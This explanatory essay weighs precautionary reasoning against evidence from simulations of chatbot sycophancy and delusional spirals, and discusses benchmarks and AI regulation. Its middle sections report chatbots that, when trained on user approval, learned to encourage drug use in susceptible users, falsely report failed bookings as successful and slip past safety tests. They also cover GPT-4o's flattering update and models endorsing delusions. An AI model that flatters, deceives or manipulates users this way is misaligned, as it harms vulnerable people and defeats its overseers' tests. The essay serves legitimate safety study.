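Under maximin, the developer should change the default, giving up 45 for certain to improve the worst case by 5, but under the regret rule she should keep it. Stephen Gardiner avoids such conflicts by restricting maximin to situations where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution requires giving up very little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, and every alternative might cause one. Steel answers that these decisions are easy under almost any rule, so they give little guidance on the hard ones.

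### Precautions that pass their own test

Steel's own solution is to require that a precaution be proportionate. According to *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines this by two conditions. *Consistency* means that the version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring less costly precautions among those that are consistent.

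Suppose a developer adopts a rule to restrict any chatbot behaviour that could cause severe mental harm by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Chandra and colleagues' model describes a possible mechanism by which flattery could cause such harm, so she considers making the chatbot dispute every belief that sounds delusional. But a frightened user who believes there is a plot against him might decide that the chatbot has joined it, stop confiding in anyone and do something desperate. If that is also plausible, the same rule forbids her remedy.

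She could look for a milder remedy. The chatbot might stop endorsing the belief without attacking it, and ask the user whom else he has talked to about it. If this could not plausibly lead to severe harm, the remedy is consistent. If other remedies are also consistent, she should choose the least burdensome.

Alternatively, she could require stronger evidence than a plausible mechanism, such as reports of actual cases. The rule would still cover flattery, because Morrin and colleagues' accounts include such cases, but it would cover confrontation only if someone had collected similar accounts of it. This makes the rule consistent again, but the simulation no longer helps trigger the precaution. So a developer who wants to act on the simulation alone has to keep the standard of evidence low and accept equally speculative objections to whatever she proposes.

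In a 2000 communication, the European Commission set out its own conditions for precautionary measures. They should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already taken. The authorities should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measures as new data arrive, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The last two conditions suit chatbots well, since developers hold the usage data that outside researchers lack.

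Applying these conditions still requires judgement. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) acknowledge the complaint that current formulations of the principle are too vague to guide decisions. "Plausible" is probably the vaguest word in the strong rule, because anyone with some imagination can think of a harm that a measure might cause.

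### Two tests for a mere possibility

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has tried to identify which possibilities are worth heeding. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he considers arguments about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Many had the form "A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we should not do A", with no estimate of how likely B was. He calls these mere possibility arguments.

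Some arguments for precaution against a merely possible harm are sound. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen. It is much less persuasive to argue that researchers should stop developing tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ because the devices might prove toxic years later. The visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down, but stopping the research could deprive people of a cure.

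People can invent arguments from merely possible harm without limit, because almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests, both of which require looking for possibilities that support the opposite conclusion.

The first is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Flying robots the size of insects might make military attacks easier, but they might also make war less likely by giving countries better intelligence about each other. If the two effects are equally plausible and important, the possibility of attack is no longer a reason to stop the research. Hansson notes that this only cancels the original argument. A stronger opposite effect is needed to justify going ahead.

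The second test is whether the alternatives could cause harms that are just as plausible and serious. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, including any funded instead, so the warning is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

The possible harm from an agreeable chatbot is a delusional spiral. Its agreement might also have the opposite effect. Someone in distress who would otherwise have told nobody might keep talking to a chatbot that agrees with him, until he accepts its suggestion to call a friend or a doctor. An opposite effect also appears in Chandra and colleagues' model, where a chatbot that always flatters is less likely than an honest one to cause a spiral in users who start out 90% confident of the truth.

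The alternative might be a chatbot that contradicts distressed users. They might feel humiliated and hide their symptoms, or switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. They might also argue back and become more attached to their beliefs by defending them. These harms are conjectures, as the spiral was until someone tested its mechanism on people. The experiments in which AI corrected false beliefs suggest that contradiction is often harmless and sometimes useful, but they weren't designed to test people in crisis, who are the ones at risk here.

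The harm might also occur without any flattery. People had delusions long before chatbots existed, and a few users in the simulation become deluded even with an honest chatbot. But the simulation shows more than a mere possibility here, because far more of its undecided, trusting users become deluded when the chatbot constantly flatters them than when it is honest or invents things at random. Within the model, then, the harm is largely specific to flattery, whereas the nano divide wasn't specific to nanotechnology at all.

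The model can't show whether contradiction does harm, because the simulated user has only a level of confidence and can't feel humiliated or leave. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore see the risks of flattery in detail but miss the risks of contradiction. Hansson warns against this kind of imbalance when he describes the fallacy of considering only the possibilities that somebody has already raised.

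In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) makes the two tests part of a longer procedure. The procedure starts with a search for possibilities in different directions, and scientists then try to specify or refute some of them. After the two tests, the next step is to assess how serious the remaining possibilities are, based on whether they are novel, unlimited in space or time, or likely to disturb a complex system. The last step is to look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect. A developer who reduced flattery for half of her users and tracked how both halves fared would have a good defence whatever the result.

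### When "if" turns into "then"

Hansson accepts that people will argue from possibilities and tries to make their arguments more disciplined. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, thinks that arguing this way is often a mistake. His examples also come mostly from nanotechnology, which some enthusiasts expected to make people immortal.

Nordmann uses the phrase "foreshortening the conditional" for arguments in which the "if" disappears and a remote possibility becomes a demand on people now. For example, we can legitimately say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But that is a different claim from saying that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder.

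The same thing can happen to a simulation. In its post about Chandra and colleagues' paper, the United Nations University called the spiral guaranteed and left out the model's conditions, such as the user's misplaced trust. A reader who starts from the post will go straight to asking what governments should do about the spiral.

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people shouldn't waste on incredible futures while real developments need attention. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, likewise support ethical work on nanotechnology but don't want it to become speculation. Chatbot developers face the same practical problem, because a safety team that spends a month on a simulated harm has less time for harms it has already documented.

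However, Nordmann treats global warming differently. He says people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. They asked about present conditions instead of debating the ethics of life under water. Delusional spiralling is similar because the chatbots exist, hundreds of millions of people use them, and researchers can check now whether users trust flattering replies. Nordmann's objection therefore applies only if researchers skip that check.

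His objection is also less convincing for harms that arrive quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends early ethical work on AI on the ground that a technology may do serious damage before anyone can develop a remedy. If so, the only time to prevent the damage is while it is still speculative. The essay gives four circumstances that strengthen the case for thinking ahead:

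- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- New discoveries could reach the whole of society soon after researchers make them.
- The outcomes could be very good or very bad.
- People have some means of influencing which outcomes occur.

Chatbots seem to meet all four, since a developer can change the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users in a single update. But the developer can remove a harmful behaviour just as fast, which weakens the argument. Early prevention matters most for damage that a later update can't repair, such as a suicide or a broken marriage, and for harms that nobody would notice in time.

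The Knight First Amendment Institute cites discrimination by machine learning as a case where precaution worked. Researchers warned that programs making decisions about people could discriminate against minorities, developers took precautions, and the damage was smaller than one might have feared. This account may well be right, but the outcome would have looked much the same if the warnings had been exaggerated. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing organisations that heeded the warnings with those that didn't.

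Judgements about what is incredible can also look mistaken later. In 2007, Nordmann's examples of speculation included Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people should consider the possibility of human-level machine intelligence within 50 years. Nordmann described this as considering the consequences of "something that remains incredible". Less than 20 years later, the Knight essay reported that even many sceptics think a thinking machine may be within reach. Anyone who had followed Nordmann's advice would have started preparing late.

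The essay's own limit on speculation is more useful. It restricts speculation to plausible extensions of today's systems, released into a society like today's, and the aim is to find features that make harm more likely rather than to predict how everything will turn out. A simulation of sycophancy easily fits within that limit.

### How often is precaution a false alarm?

Critics of precaution say it has led governments to regulate harmless things, and its defenders say governments have far more often ignored real dangers. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a report on warnings that governments had failed to heed. While preparing it, the editors invited industry representatives to send cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

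In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second report in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases. They drew on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They then compared each case with the current science, starting with international reviews.

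To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have taken measures against a suspected risk, and there must since have been at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real, on a scale where that means 67% to 95%. Only four of the 88 cases qualified:

- the American plan of 1976 to vaccinate everyone against swine flu
- an American warning label of 1977 on the sweetener saccharin
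- the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow irradiated food
- a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

In about a third of the 88 cases, Hansen and Tickner judged the risk real. In another third, including brain cancer from mobile phones, they thought the science was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on and measures that traded one risk for another. They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

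The numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. The researchers upheld four of the 88 complaints, but that doesn't show what share of precautionary measures proved needless. To calculate that share, they would have had to start with a list of measures that governments adopted on weak evidence, whether or not anyone complained about them.

The definition also favours precaution, because doubtful cases count as not false. If half of the 30 or so unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to about 19. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure precaution's record but objected that the original study used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. Acid rain shows how much the count depends on these labels. American critics had said that it posed little threat to forests, and a government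 programme found no known damage in most forests but some damage in sensitive mountain forests. Hansen and Tickner therefore count the risk as real. Their count neither supports nor refutes the view that the government overreacted to a small risk.

According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, Mazur examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, a false-alarm rate of 42%. This figure is very different from Hansen and Tickner's, but they counted differently, leaving out any warning that led to no regulation.

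Simulated harms usually begin as warnings, so Mazur's figure may be more relevant, though it comes from a small sample in another era. The warnings he studied were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised institution and weren't part of a wave of scares. The signs are mixed for Chandra and colleagues' warning, which came from researchers but followed months of newspaper stories about chatbots and delusions.

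A warning can also do damage even if it doesn't lead to regulation. Hansen and Tickner exclude the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism because no government restricted the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Similarly, news reports about a simulated harm might lead some people to stop using a chatbot that was helping them.

### A false alarm isn't always a bad decision

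In January 1976, 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918, and experts believed that new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the population of about 200 million. The epidemic never came, but some 40 million people had the vaccine, and a few of them died as a result.

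The previous flu pandemic, in 1968, had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar economic loss, a $135 million programme would have been worthwhile at any probability of a pandemic above about 7%, even ignoring the lives saved. Counting the harm from the vaccine, which this calculation leaves out, would raise that threshold. Still, the calculation suggests that the programme could have been a reasonable risk to take, even though it turned out badly.

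One member of the committee that advised officials suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues thought that distribution would then take too long. If officials could have distributed the vaccine quickly, they could have kept most of the protection without injecting 40 million people against a disease that never spread.

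### The hole in the ozone layer

The best-known success of early action also began with a theoretical mechanism. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

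$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply. Governments agreed on international limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that action from 1987 onwards avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Those benefits come mainly from the international agreement, but the American ban had already cut emissions of gases that stay in the air for decades.

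The first CFC ban was narrow, so Americans would have lost very little if Molina and Rowland had been wrong. Manufacturers could use other propellants in most spray cans, or sell pumps and roll-on sticks instead. The ban exempted essential uses such as some medical sprays, and it didn't cover refrigerators or air conditioners, for which substitutes were harder to find. Given what people knew in 1978, the ban was a good decision, and it would have been one even if the ozone layer had turned out to be fine.

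One success, the ozone case, doesn't show that governments should act on every plausible mechanism of harm. People remember it partly because the danger proved real. Chemists could also measure the reactions in a laboratory, and chlorine reacts with ozone the same way in the stratosphere. Nobody can be equally sure that real people respond to a chatbot the way simulated users do.

Even so, the 1974 theory implied only a gradual thinning of the ozone layer, not the hole, which formed because of additional reactions on icy clouds over the poles. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical but underestimated the damage it could do. Models that omit part of a mechanism can underestimate harm as well as overestimate it, so the spiral model's simplicity does not guarantee that it overestimates the harm.

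A less flattering chatbot may also be a worse substitute for a flattering one than pump sprays were for aerosol cans, because few people cared what propelled their deodorant, but users notice when a chatbot stops agreeing with them.

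## What have AI developers changed on the strength of simulations?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had simulated how training on users' approval could produce such a chatbot. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company had acted on the simulation, so the case is mainly useful for working out what OpenAI would have gained by doing so.

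### Training on simulated approval

After a language model has learned from a large amount of text, developers train it further by having it write replies and rewarding the better ones. Paid annotators have traditionally rated the replies. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, are free and reflect what keeps customers happy, so developers have a strong commercial reason to use them too.

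Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. In most of their settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained version, and repeated the process.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking chatbot was telling users that their bookings had succeeded.

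It isn't very surprising that a chatbot learns to do what every user rewards. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and to behave well with everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart by background details about the user, and it lost no approval from the other 98% by encouraging the 2%. A developer who read 50 of its conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user.

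The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm to therapy users, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling.

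Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, and they admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. But their result depends on fewer assumptions about people than the model of delusional spiralling does. They trained a real language model with a working method, and had to assume only that a small minority of users will reward a harmful reply. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found a milder version of the problem when human annotators supplied the ratings.

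### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

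Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

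In both cases, users' ratings pulled a chatbot towards agreement and the usual tests missed the problem. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier statement by OpenAI that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Williams and colleagues had listed short-sighted ratings as one reason that users' approval can mislead.

The simulation only partly matches the OpenAI episode, though. In the simulation, training maximised approval, while at OpenAI approval was one reward among several. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. It also didn't report that the model had singled out susceptible users, which was the simulation's most original and worrying result. Researchers had already linked human feedback to sycophancy in 2022 and 2023, so the episode adds little support for the simulation's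 new findings.

OpenAI could have acted on the simulation by adding a sycophancy test to its release process, as it promised to do afterwards. That would have taken some staff time and perhaps caused a short delay. Leaving users' ratings out of the training would have been a bigger sacrifice, because a thumbs-down usually means that something really did go wrong. A simulation with artificial users was probably enough to justify adding the test, but not giving up the ratings.

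The test might not have been enough to catch the danger that Williams and colleagues described. Their harmful chatbots often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference at all. Such a test would probably have caught the April update, which flattered people in general, but could have missed a chatbot that flattered only susceptible users. The researchers suggest inspecting suspicious replies in the training conversations, which only the developer can do.

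OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests look good. This commits OpenAI to acting on unconfirmed evidence, though it made the promise only after a real failure.

### Tests with simulated users

Simulated users have more clearly influenced how people test chatbots. *Spiral-Bench* (Paech, 2025) automates the whole test. The language model Kimi K2 plays a suggestible "seeker" who starts from one of 30 prompts, and after 20 turns a third model grades the chatbot on nine behaviors. Four are protective, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and five are risky, such as reinforcing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points in 2025, while a version of DeepSeek-R1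 scored 22.4.

Kirgis and colleagues used 14 of these prompts to audit ChatGPT. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, though even GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often towards the end. Suggesting help later seems more useful if the user is getting worse, and an average over the whole conversation would not show this difference.

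The audit also gives a reason to distrust old scores. When Paech tested the chat version of GPT-5 through the API in August 2025, it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, the ratio had reversed. The August result may not conflict with GPT-5's high score on Spiral-Bench, because OpenAI offered more than one version of GPT-5 and they may behave differently. A regulator who asked whether "GPT-5" had passed would therefore need to know which version the testers used, and when.

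A 20-turn conversation is short compared with those in reported cases, so Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) wrote a longer one for *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The researchers then gave the transcript to five other models as if it were their own past conversation and added a new message from Lee, such as a proposal to stop his psychiatric medication or a question about whether the chatbot loves him. They also tested each model with only the first 50 turns and with no history.

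People scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as adding to the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it. The averages below cover all three lengths of history.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Significant effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
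| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | More safety, slightly less risk |

GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 with no conversation history, and the model told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. After 116 turns, its score was 2.12 and it described itself as an "emergent mind". Testing only opening messages would have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was in a long conversation, and would have underrated the two safest models.

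The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers collected only one reply for each combination of model, message and history, although repeating two of the combinations five times gave mostly consistent results. They used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, not the flattering update. Because the models continued a conversation that another chatbot had helped to create, the test shows how well each model deals with an established delusion, but not whether it would have encouraged Lee to develop one.

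Even without evidence about real users, Nicholls and colleagues can conclude that bad behaviour isn't an unavoidable feature of the technology, because two products behaved well under the same conditions in which three behaved badly. Nicholls told Futurism that a standard some models can meet "should be achievable industry-wide". In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, he credits OpenAI and Anthropic with real effort, but says that the pressure to release models quickly leaves some companies little time for safety research.

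Later models still differ widely in how often they endorse delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports rates of 62.3% for Grok 4.20, 32.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 59.8%, so Google's models seem to have improved considerably on this measure.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

All these tests measure what a chatbot does, not how it affects a person's beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, expressed more affection for Lee as the conversation history got longer, while urging him to seek help from other people. Nicholls and colleagues say they can't tell whether this warmth would make a real user more likely to take the advice or more dependent on the chatbot, because Lee's next message was the same whatever the chatbot said.

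The results depend on who plays the user, even when they are taken only as measures of the chatbot. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly with Spiral-Bench's simulated user, a "seeker", but quite well with the characters written for the paper. Simulated users can also behave absurdly. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user played by Kimi K2 agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't calibrated the character against real conversations.

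The comparisons described earlier found that simulators were more cooperative and more uniform than real people on everyday tasks. Researchers have begun to check simulated patients more carefully. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two raters trained in clinical psychology checked a sample of the simulated user's messages for the intended distress and delusion. The researchers also ran each character with the same level of distress but no delusion, to separate the effects of the two. The raters' check shows that experts recognise the symptoms in the messages, but not that a real patient would write them.

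*SimAI* (2026) used 42 simulated users and the Lee study's scoring method to compare three of the same models. Claude Opus 4.5 again scored safest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. Its top score in both studies is reassuring because a researcher played the user in one and software did in the other, but any flaw in the scoring would affect both. *SimAI* says its safety estimates depend on how realistic its simulator is, and recommends comparing them with role-play by experts and, where ethical, with real conversations.

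The tests are also likely to overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. An eager simulated seeker who never loses interest may draw out more bad behaviour than an ordinary user would. A test of 20 turns in a fresh chat leaves out the weeks of conversation and stored memories that may have made real cases worse. These tests are therefore reasonable evidence that one chatbot is safer than another if the ranking holds across several kinds of simulated user, but poor evidence of how often either one harms anybody.

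### From the spiral model to a benchmark

Simulations have also influenced what researchers build. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark for chatbots that encourage users to become attached to them. Their main concern, for which they cite Chandra and colleagues' simulation, is that a chatbot's small concessions accumulate over a conversation, so they test up to 12 turns instead of one.

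Singh and colleagues ran 800 conversations with eight models from four companies. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users, who were four characters including a student who wants help with homework and a recently widowed retiree. In some conversations, the character gradually treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In the control conversations, the character did none of these. When the character did all three, six of the eight models encouraged the attachment significantly more than in the control conversations.

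The benchmark reproduces only part of the mechanism that inspired it. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user's confidence rises or falls with the chatbot's replies. The character in *CoMPASS* is told to keep escalating even if the chatbot resists, although it can end the conversation if the resistance makes further escalation implausible. The test can therefore show that a chatbot goes along with an escalating user, but not that its replies cause the escalation.

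Singh and colleagues also found a problem with using models as graders. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored all 800 conversations. Their rankings of the conversations had a correlation of 0.80, which researchers commonly accept as good agreement, but their scores led to opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 comparisons planned in advance. Much of the 0.80 came from large differences between chatbots. The planned comparisons were between conversations with the same chatbot, and within each chatbot's conversations the correlation averaged only 0.47. The graders did agree on how the eight chatbots ranked, so Singh and colleagues treat that ranking as their reliable finding.

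### A training method tested in a simulated loop

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulation in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* to evaluate a remedy for chatbots counting the same evidence more than once when their own claims are sent back to them. For example, if a chatbot reads a report and a user then sends it a summary of that report and a quotation from the summary, it may count three pieces of evidence instead of one.

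The method trains a model on matched sets of reports. In some, the extra reports only repeat an earlier one, and the training penalises the model for changing its answer. In others, the extra reports include a new observation, and the training penalises the model unless it changes its answer by the right amount. After eight rounds of repetition, the answers of models trained this way had drifted about 90% less than those of models with ordinary training.

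The researchers then put the models in a feedback loop with a simulated human. If $q$ is the model's probability that the answer is yes and $\tau$ is the human's trust in it, then in each round

$$c = |2q-1|, \qquad \tau_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,\tau + 0.4\,c, \qquad m = 1 + \min\{2,\ \lfloor 3\,\tau_{\text{new}}\,c \rfloor\}$$

$c$ is the model's confidence, $m$ is the number of times the human repeats the model's claim back to it, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If trust starts at 0.8 and the model is 95% sure, $c$ is 0.9, trust rises to 0.84, and the human repeats the claim three times. If the model is only 60% sure, the human repeats the claim once. A more confident model therefore hears its claim repeated more often, which can make it more confident still. The new training reduced errors in this loop by 65% to 77% for one model and by 79% to 91% for the other.

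The "human" is just the formula, and nobody has shown that people's trust follows it. The loop does test whether the training still works when a model's own answers affect its later input. The models also had an advantage that a real chatbot often lacks, because the prompts specified which reports came from which other reports. In the model of delusional spiralling, the user is the one who mistakes selected evidence for independent evidence, so a chatbot that never made this mistake could still flatter a user who did.

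### What changed in the products

The best-documented changes to products followed public controversy. Kirgis and colleagues note that the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came after a period of intense criticism and lawsuits. Tests with simulated users measured the improvement, but public pressure probably did more to cause it. OpenAI has also begun sending particularly sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before replying.

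Anthropic comes closer to using simulations routinely. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the company tracked how often Claude Opus 4.5 encouraged delusions and, in its safety report, claimed a marked improvement over the previous generation. Anthropic has also described testing its models by starting them partway through a conversation, as in the Lee study. The main advantage of such tests over waiting for complaints is that a company can run them before release and without exposing a vulnerable person to the product.

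Some users experienced the changes as a loss. Kirgis and colleagues cite news reports of a backlash against GPT-5's colder replies in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive soon discussed bringing back GPT-4o, which the company finally retired in 2026. Singh and colleagues cite a study of an online community for people with AI partners, which found grief among members when a company replaced one model version with another. They also cite research in which some users of the companion app Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

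A chatbot that challenges users' beliefs will sometimes contradict people who are right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 users each state a belief and 900 of them are right. A chatbot that challenged 80% of the false beliefs and 10% of the true ones would challenge 80 people who were wrong and 90 who were right. Making the chatbot disagree more often would catch more delusions, but it would probably also annoy more people who weren't delusional.

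Developers may be able to reduce this drawback by making chatbots better at judging what people want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe users who requested personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers, yet people said they expect more objectivity from an AI than from another person asked the same question. The researchers made the replies less sycophantic by adjusting the models' internal representation of what the user wanted. However, one adjustment, which represented the user as wanting objectivity, had the opposite effect from the one they expected.

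## How much evidence do regulators ask for before they act?

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against mass casualties and other catastrophes. No AI system had caused such a catastrophe, and Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Most people would agree with that, but they differ on what counts as evidence and how much of it a regulator needs.

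The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition's warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared. The 2026 edition keeps the term because AI still changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks.

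### The case against a high bar

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation helps keep the evidence weak. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also prefer to study what is easy to measure, and a benchmark score is much easier to get than a record of how someone's beliefs changed over several months.

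A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if one launch in ten ended in disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still be about 39% ($0.9^9$).

Simulations can partly fill these gaps, because they can cover a harm that nobody has measured. But modellers also choose what to study, and they turned to delusional spirals after newspapers had widely publicized the problem.

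Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with an AI system, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, whose purpose is to produce the missing understanding.

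Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, pay for independent assessments, and report on security, computing power and how to shut a system down. The goals most relevant to delusional spirals are regular reports on a product's effects after release, prompt reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the goals and the United States fully met one. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the EU required monitoring reports after release.

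One of their arguments applies directly to simulations. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court can order the companies to hand over the documents. A developer that simulates vulnerable users and records that its chatbot deludes them has created evidence for anyone who sues it, while a competitor that never ran the simulation has no such record to hand over. A rule that makes every developer run these tests removes the advantage of not testing.

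Casper and colleagues understate the drawbacks of their proposals. They call the downside of making a few extra companies register their systems "practically negligible", which is fair, but monitoring for delusions requires a person or program to read private conversations. Many of the goals also apply only to frontier systems, the most advanced ones. A companion app built on an older, cheaper model could do more harm to lonely people than a frontier model used mostly to write software. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues mention the number of users as an alternative threshold, which would suit this harm better.

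### What the tobacco comparison leaves out

Casper and colleagues quote three similar calls for more evidence, from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the climate sceptic Fred Singer in 1990, and members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024. The similarity is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A company facing regulation will ask for more evidence whether or not its product is harmful, so the request has a Bayes factor close to 1. The makers of saccharin could have made the same request in 1977, and later science would have supported them.

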